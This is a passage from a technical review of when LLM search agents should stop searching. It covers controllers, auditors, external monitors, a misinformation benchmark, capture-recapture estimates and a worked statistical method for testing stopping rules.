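The next table compares four of the seven agents with and without the controller. BrowseComp-Plus questions have short answers. NeuCLIR has none to score, so its measure is the share of known relevant documents that the agent found.

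| Agent | BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy | Searches | NeuCLIR, recall | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebWeaver | 47.8 → 51.3 | 75.0 → 50.7 | 49.0 → 50.0 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 37.9 → 47.9 | 77.8 → 33.6 | 49.1 → 55.6 | 62.1 → 34.4 |
| CPM-Explore | 30.5 → 29.7 | 29.6 → 21.7 | 52.1 → 42.5 | 25.5 → 12.5 |
| CPM-Report | 11.7 → 12.0 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 44.5 → 48.7 | 20.6 → 22.2 |

The controller raised Tongyi-DR's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by ten points while cutting its searches by more than half. CPM-Report, which had tended to stop too early, ran more searches and found more. CPM-Explore's recall on NeuCLIR fell by almost ten points when the controller halved its searches, although Soudani and colleagues write that performance improved or held steady for every agent. Five of the seven agents searched more on NeuCLIR, so the average reduction in searches there came from the other two.

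The controller's errors also appear in individual questions. When it told an agent to stop, the agent ended with more relevant documents than it found without the controller on 30% to 41% of questions, depending on the test set, and with fewer on 15% to 18%. These comparisons are with the agents' own stopping decisions, and a fixed limit might have saved many of the same searches. The controller also rewrites queries, so its gains don't measure the value of stopping alone.

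Novelty was the most useful signal. Without it, agents searched far less and recall usually fell. Coverage raised recall on BrowseComp-Plus, where the dataset supplies the criteria. On the other two test sets, a model had to write the criteria, and all four agents in the published comparison found more documents when the controller did not use coverage. HALT had the same problem with generated claims.

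### Letting the agent only propose to stop

In *Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026), the searching agent can propose to stop but can't make the final decision. When it proposes to stop, a second component, the auditor, tries to write the answer from the saved evidence and checks whether anything is missing, whether the evidence supports the answer, and whether the facts fit together. If the attempt fails, the auditor identifies the gap, and the searching agent must change direction in its next action.

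The system also interrupts long runs of similar searches. After five searches, the agent must choose which documents to keep, then either change direction or propose to stop. A separate component stores the saved evidence and the directions already tried. The whole process is limited to 40 turns.

On the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the full system kept 57.8% of the relevant documents in its final evidence. Removing the auditor lowered this to 52.1%, and removing the component that manages the saved evidence lowered it to 44.7%. A single agent with all three roles described in its prompt reached 55.4%, so using separate agents added only 2.4 points. The full system's score ranged from 55.0% to 61.5% across random seeds, so the smaller differences are hard to rely on.

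In 1,667 cases where the auditor refused to let the agent stop, at least one document that directly supported the answer was still missing. Further searching found at least one of the missing documents in 347 of these cases (21%). In another 1,277 refusals, the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. Some of these refusals may still have been right, because the auditor reads only the documents the agent chose to keep, but the agent needed to reread old results rather than search for new ones.

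An auditor that finds gaps by trying to write the answer suits a report better than an open-ended list. If it tries to write a section on costs and has no figures, the gap is obvious. But if the search has found only eight of ten companies, writing the list won't reveal that two are missing unless the question or the evidence mentions a total.

### Refusing an early ending from outside

An outside program can also restart an agent that has reported it is finished. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, built a monitor that launches the agent, waits until the result files are complete, and sends a summary to a separate judge model. Depending on the judge's verdict, the monitor does nothing, sends a correction, or reopens the run with new instructions. The run ends only when the monitor records it as finished, even if the agent has already submitted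 its final report.

This avoids relying on a model to act on its own judgement, which models often fail to do. Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that a prompt can't do the same, because it has no effect once the agent has stopped. When they added a paragraph encouraging the agent to draw on ideas from other fields, it combined several mechanisms sooner but still stopped after one shallow pass.

They tested the loop on scientific modelling rather than document search. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. In one run, the monitor rejected a state that looked finished and forced the agent to try combinations it had skipped, but the agent still kept the original model. In another, the monitor blocked the agent from stopping at a result no better than chance variation. These are individual logged runs with no average effect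 reported, so they show that the mechanism works but not that it is worth using.

In the same study, two candidate models had almost identical overall scores, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the higher-scoring one lost 0.086 in northern forest regions while the other lost only 0.004. An overall quality score for a report could hide a bad section in the same way, so an outside loop for reports should check each section or requirement separately. The loop also needs its own budget, because otherwise the agent would run forever if the judge never accepted the report.

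### A document that seems to settle the question

An agent may also stop because it has found a direct but false answer. In *DRNoise*, a July 2026 benchmark, one false document cut strong models' accuracy by 66 to 88 points. The tasks have definite answers, but the agent has to assemble them from scattered records. One task is to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The records point to Brindle Components, but the false document, a short trade review, names Orison Fabrication.

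A single late delivery by Orison would refute the review, but to confirm Brindle, the agent has to check its certificate and all three shipments. Refuting a false claim can therefore take much less searching than finding the right answer, and the agent could at least reject Orison while it continued to look.

GPT-5.4 often didn't get that far. It retrieved at least one truthful record on all 100 tasks, but on the 68 tasks where the false document changed its answer from right to wrong, it had retrieved a complete set of supporting records only 10 times. Stopping too soon is only part of the problem, however. In two of the three trajectories that *DRNoise* analyses in detail, the agent gave the false answer after a search had already returned a record that refuted it. The benchmark separates the two faults with

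$$d = (1 - r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1,$$

where $d$ is the chance of giving the false answer and $r$ is the chance of finding a refutation before stopping. The agent gives the false answer with probability $\delta_0$ if it hasn't found one and $\delta_1$ if it has. Suppose $r = 0.5$, $\delta_0 = 1$ and $\delta_1 = 0.3$. Then $d = 0.65$, and even an agent that always found the refutation would still be wrong 30% of the time.

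More searching raises only $r$. The benchmark's simpler formula, for an agent that may stop at each of $m$ stages with probability $s$, assumed that every search advances the agent one stage. If a search does so only with probability $p$, the chance of completing the refutation with an unlimited budget is

$$r = \left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m.$$

In the earlier example, with three stages and a 20% chance of stopping, $r$ falls from 51% to 30% if only half the searches make progress, because the agent has more chances to stop.

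Specific instructions can help. Two prompts with instructions to treat summaries differently from underlying records raised the number of correct answers to 67 and 64, compared with 28 for a general request to verify the evidence. Those prompts were written for this trap, so they would probably help less in ordinary use. Making the source look less reliable also helped. When the false claim came from an anonymous forum post, the model adopted it on 54% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, compared with 84% for the trade review. Attributing the claim to an official audit report made almost no difference (83%).

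### Estimating what is missing

None of these methods estimates how many items remain to be found. People who write systematic reviews, which aim to include every study on a question, sometimes estimate this by comparing two searches. The technique, called capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals.

Suppose one search finds 20 relevant studies, a second finds 15, and 10 appear in both. The second search found 10 of the first search's 20, so it seems to catch about half of what exists. If its 15 studies are half the total, there are about 30. In general,

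$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each search and $m$ is the number found by both. Together the searches have found $20 + 15 - 10 = 25$ different studies, so about five are missing. A designer could then weigh the value of five more studies against the cost of finding them.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With 12 studies in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 25, and with 8 it would be 37.5. The estimate also rises if the agent fails to match two names for the same company, because the overlap then looks smaller.

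The method also assumes that the searches are independent, so that an item found by the first is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. A language model's searches seldom are. The same model writes both sets of queries, using the same vocabulary and looking in the same places, and the search engine tends to rank the same prominent pages first. Wang, Ji and colleagues found that several agents drifted back towards the words of their first query as the search went on, and the repeated documents in Soudani and colleagues' experiments also suggest that successive searches overlap.

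The formula can underestimate the total even when neither search influences the other. Suppose 40 items exist, 20 prominent and 20 obscure, and each search has a 90% chance of finding any prominent item and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each search finds 20 items, and 16.4 appear in both. The formula then gives a total of about 24.4, and the searches have found 23.6 between them, so the list looks almost complete when about 16 items are missing.

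Running the second search in a fresh conversation, with a different model and a different search engine or database, should reduce the dependence between the searches but won't remove it. The agent running the second search also shouldn't see the first one's results, because avoiding what has already been found shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high. When the two searches are separate but similar, the estimate is usually too low, so a small overlap is a good reason to keep searching, while a large one is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

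## Testing a stopping rule

Developers can test a stopping rule before any user depends on it if they have questions with known short answers. The test has to count the correct answers lost as well as the searches saved, and check whether a slightly smaller fixed search budget would have done just as well.

Weimeng Luo's *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* is a good running example because it reports every stage, including the ones that went badly. Luo added a judge to Search-R1 and left the agent's model, retriever and four-search budget unchanged. The judge is a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 3,009 states to give a verdict on the evidence and list any gaps, in the style of S2G-RAG. Only the verdict affects the search. The system turns it into a score and stops searching when the score reaches a threshold.

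### Record the loop without the new rule

The builder first runs the existing loop on questions with known answers and saves every state. At each state, the builder asks the model to answer in a separate copy of the conversation.

Search-R1 made 523 searches on Luo's first 200 questions. That gives 723 states, one at the start of each question and one after each search. If the builder records an answer at each state, they can test any stopping rule, at any threshold, without running new searches. They find the first state where the rule would stop, take the answer recorded there and count the searches made so far.

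Replay works only if the rule does nothing except stop the search. A judge that also shapes the next query changes which documents come back, so it must be tested in live runs. Zhang and colleagues compared replay with live runs of their rule that forces an answer after five useless results. Replay gave success rates of 37.8%, 27.1% and 21.6% for three models, and live runs gave 37.2%, 27.1% and 22.4%.

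Early and final answers should come from the same prompt, or the comparison will mix the effects of stopping and of different wording. Roh and Han used the same model to extract an answer from the evidence for every rule they compared. In a check on 200 questions, FLARE scored 0% exact match with its own answers and 13.5% with the extractor. Switching to a larger extractor raised all scores by 3 to 13 points, but HALT stayed within 0.7 points of the full search.

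Ordinary trajectories end where the agent chose to stop, so they can reveal over-search but not under-search. To see what a longer search would have found, the builder has to force the agent to continue. Luo kept 75 such forced states separate from the rest because they don't show what Search-R1 does on its own.

### Measure the room for improvement

At 143 of the 523 searches (27.3%), Search-R1 searched again even though the right answer was already available. Luo used two oracles to work out how much a perfect stopping rule could help.

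The quality oracle takes the earliest right answer on each trajectory, if there is one. It raises exact match from 46.5 to 51.5, a gain of ten questions. The cost oracle intervenes only on questions that Search-R1 already gets right, and stops each at its first right answer. It keeps exact match at 46.5 and eliminates 131 searches, a quarter of the total.

So no stopping rule could gain more than five points here. The other 48.5% of questions had no right answer at any recorded state, and answering them would require better queries, a better retriever or a better answering model. If the oracles had shown almost no gain, there would have been little reason to train a judge.

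Both figures are ceilings, and probably generous ones, because an oracle also accepts lucky guesses.

### Compare with fixed budgets at equal cost

The fixed-budget scores in the earlier table, including 43.0 for two searches and 46.0 for three, came from the same records. Search-R1 averaged 2.6 searches and scored 46.5. Giving a random 61.5% of questions three searches and the rest two would average the same number of searches and score about 44.8, assuming every question used its full budget. By that estimate, Search-R1's stopping decisions added less than two points, or about three questions.

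Which simple rule is the strongest baseline depends on the penalty for each search. Zhang and colleagues replayed three kinds of rule on three models: stopping at a fixed cap, stopping after several results in a row were judged useless, and stopping at whichever came first. They then picked the best rule in hindsight for each model at three penalty levels. A fixed cap alone won in three of the nine cases. For Qwen3-8B, the best rule with no penalty was to answer after seven results. When each search subtracted 0.05 of the credit for a right answer, the best rule was to answer after three useless results in a row or five results in total, whichever came first. Picking and scoring the rules on the same data overstates their performance, but a new rule that performs much worse than they do isn't ready.

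The ranking can also change with how much loss the operator accepts. In experiments by Dong and colleagues on stopping a model's reasoning, the better choice between a trained rule and a fixed budget switched in 8 of 15 settings as the permitted share of lost questions rose from 5% to 20%. The comparison should therefore use the same loss limit as the finished system.

### Set the threshold and the acceptable loss in advance

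Luo trained the judge on 900 questions, set its threshold on another 100, and kept 800 for the final test. The final test excluded the 200 questions from the first stage because Luo had already studied their results.

Stopping was safe if the right answer was already available. On the 100 questions, a threshold had to mark at least ten states "stop", and stopping had to be safe in at least 90% of them. Among the thresholds that met both conditions, Luo chose the one that marked the largest number of safe stops. It marked 11 states, and 10 of them were safe.

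Luo also fixed the acceptable loss beforehand, at two points of exact match, and used a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the logic of such a test. If $d$ is the new system's score minus the old one's and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: d \le -\varepsilon, \qquad H_1: d > -\varepsilon.$$

The null hypothesis is that the new system is unacceptably worse. We reject it only if the lower end of the confidence interval for $d$ lies above $-\varepsilon$.

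A non-inferiority test rightly requires evidence that any loss from the stopping rule is within the margin. An ordinary significance test can find "no significant difference" because it used too few questions, whereas a non-inferiority test with too few questions usually fails. HALT with gold claims failed Roh and Han's test on HotpotQA because 1,000 questions left too much uncertainty. Exact match fell by only 0.9 points, but the interval ran from −2.6 to +0.8, past the two-point margin.

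The width of the interval depends mostly on how many answers the rule changes. If it turns $b$ right answers wrong and $c$ wrong answers right among $n$ questions, the standard error of $d$ is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

HALT lost 40 answers and gained 31, which gives an interval of about 1.7 points on either side. A rule that rarely stops the loop changes few answers, so its interval is very narrow, and a rule that never stops the loop has $d = 0$ and passes. Luo therefore also required the whole confidence interval for the change in searches to lie below zero.

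A margin of two percentage points is common but not always sensible. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses it because 2,000 test items are too few to reliably detect a much smaller difference, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. The right margin also depends on how many searches the rule saves. At the earlier prices of a dollar for a right answer and five cents for a search, losing two points of accuracy costs two cents per question, so the rule would have to save 0.4 searches per question to break even.

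### Judge the first stop on each trajectory

A judge can look excellent on individual states and still make a bad stopping rule. If $s_t$ is its score at state $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, the loop stops at

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge \theta\},$$

and every later state ceases to matter. A missed stop usually costs one more search, after which the judge gets another chance. A false stop can't be undone.

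Suppose the judge scores three successive states 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and only the last has the right answer. The judge ranks the states perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 the loop stops at the second state and returns a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.8 fixes this question, but the loop would run past the best state on another question where that state scores only 0.7.

Luo had this problem with an earlier judge trained only on yes-or-no labels. The judge's average precision rose from 0.732 to 0.828, where 1 means that every state where stopping is safe scores above every other state. The system stopped whenever the judge assigned "yes" a higher probability than "no". Searches fell from 2.64 to 1.43 per question, and exact match fell from 36.5 to 31.5.

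Training the judge to also list the gaps cut its wrong stop verdicts from 99 to 24. Exact match recovered to 35.5, with 2.39 searches per question. This score was only 1.5 points above that of an untrained judge with the same output format, and the interval for the difference ran from −1 to +4. The gap lists made the judge more cautious, but this experiment doesn't show that they improved the whole system.

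A builder should therefore choose the threshold by replaying whole trajectories. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) does this for a model's reasoning, using Learn-then-Test to test the complete procedure's error rate at each threshold.

### The final test

On the 800 reserved questions, the trained judge met both of Luo's conditions.

| Measure | Search-R1 alone | With the judge | Difference (95% interval) |
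|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 44.875% | 44.25% | −0.625 points (−1.25 to 0) |
| Searches, total | 2,081 | 2,004 | −77, or 3.7% |
| Searches per question | 2.601 | 2.505 | −0.096 (−0.120 to −0.074) |

The judge turned six right answers wrong and one wrong answer right. The narrow interval for exact match is unsurprising because so few answers changed.

The saving is small compared with the quarter of searches that the cost oracle removed in the earlier sample. Skipping the 77 searches saves $3.85 at five cents each, but the five lost answers cost $5 at a dollar each, so a rule can meet both of Luo's conditions and still lose money. Even if running the judge were free, it would save money only if each search cost more than about 6.5 cents.

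Luo didn't compare the judge with fixed budgets on these 800 questions. On the earlier 200, going from three searches to two lowered the score by three points. As a rough estimate, making that cut on about one question in ten would save as many searches as the judge did and lower the score by about 0.3 points. This estimate comes from different questions and from uniform budgets, so it doesn't prove that the judge is worse. But the test doesn't show that the judge's stopping points are better than those of a slightly tighter budget.

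#### Unsafe stops

The judge ended the search early on 69 questions. The right answer was available for 42 of them but not for the other 27 (39%), which Luo calls unsafe stops. The search could safely have ended early on 294 questions, so the judge made only 14% of the possible safe stops.

It may seem odd that 27 unsafe stops lowered the score by only five questions. On many questions Search-R1 was going to be wrong however long it searched, and stopping early on one of those costs nothing in exact match. A few unsafe stops may also reflect the definition, which a state can fail even though the final answer is still right. Depending on what a builder counts, the same run gives very different error rates:

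| What to count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net fall in exact match | (6 − 1) / 800 | 0.6% |
| Right answers lost, among all questions | 6 / 800 | 0.8% |
| Right answers lost, among early stops | 6 / 69 | 8.7% |
| Unsafe stops, among early stops | 27 / 69 | 39% |

An operator who only wants to save money can use the first two rows. The last row matters if a later step relies on a stop to mean that the evidence is sufficient, for example to show the user a "verified" label. That label would be wrong about two times in five.

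Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, distinguish the same two kinds of risk for models that can withhold an answer. In one coding test, the model submitted wrong answers on 4.8% of all problems, but 8.1% of the answers it submitted were wrong. Their method limits the first rate, but the second can be much higher if the model submits few answers.

#### How 91% became 62%

On the 100 questions used to set the threshold, 91% of the states marked "stop" were safe. At the same threshold, the share fell to 62% in the final test.

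Eleven marks were far too few to set a threshold on. With 10 right out of 11, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 62% to 98%. If the true rate was 62%, a threshold fixed in advance would still get at least 10 of 11 right about 4% of the time. Luo chose the threshold by its results on those same questions, which makes it more likely that the threshold did well by luck.

A builder needs 29 stops without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a single threshold is right more than 90% of the time. Choosing among ten thresholds with 90% confidence in the whole selection takes 44. Luo's judge marked 11 states in 100 questions, so collecting 44 would take about 400 questions, and more if any were wrong.

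The questions also differed, because Luo took the threshold-setting ones from HotpotQA's training set and the final ones from its development set. Search-R1 had trained on HotpotQA's training questions, which may be why it scored 53% on the first group and 45% on the second. A judge that looks safe on questions the agent usually gets right can look much worse on harder ones. The questions for setting a threshold should therefore come from the intended use, and neither the agent nor the judge should have trained on them.

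Raising the threshold afterwards wouldn't have solved the problem, because at 90% on the final questions the judge would have caught only 0.6% of the safe opportunities. Its scores were also less well calibrated than the untrained judge's, with an expected calibration error of 0.29 against 0.12, although it ranked the states better.

### Checklist

- **Charge for the judge.** Luo counted searches but not the computation that the judge used. Such costs can reverse a result. With Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues' enforced rule beat a stated budget by one point of success. When every search and every judgement call cost 0.05, the rule's net score was 0.07 and the stated budget's was 0.27. Reading the judgements from the agent's existing reasoning brought the rule back to 0.27. If users are waiting, check the slowest questions as well as the average, since an adaptive rule can save searches overall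 while making some questions take longer.

- **Count every rule you tried.** The best of many candidates will look better than it is, which is why TASR's designers froze their choice from 381 rules before testing it elsewhere. One of the signals that Kieback and colleagues considered was a second model's judgement of whether the evidence supported the answer. It separated right from wrong answers well on the tuning questions (0.43 standard deviations) but poorly on new ones (0.18). The repeated-answer signal went from 0.40 to 0.48. If the final test itself covers several rules or datasets, correct for the number of tests, as Roh and Han did for their twelve.

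- **Read the answers marked wrong.** Exact match can mistake a change of wording for the effect of stopping. In *Inside-Out* (2025), people checked 135 answers that had failed exact match but that a judging model had accepted, and 129 were right. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports a gap of 81.9 points between exact match and a judging model for one model's HotpotQA answers. Formatting errors can also hit one rule harder than another. Some of Zhang and colleagues' agents, when told to finish, submitted the literal word "answer". Asking them again cut the enforced rule's lead over a stated budget from 6.6 points to 2.2 for Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

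- **Test again when the data change.** A threshold set on one collection may stop far too often or hardly ever on another. Dong and colleagues recommend a regular audit after launch, in which the operator runs a labelled sample of real questions both with the rule and to the full budget. If the rule loses more right answers than the limit allows, it needs recalibrating. The sample has to include questions that the rule didn't stop early, because the limit applies to all of them.

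- **Break the search tool on purpose.** Luo's test used a working retriever, so it can't show what the judge does when every result is useless. Include some runs where the tool never recovers and others where it recovers after a few failures, as Zhang and colleagues did. Then double the search budget to check whether the stopping point follows the evidence or only the deadline.
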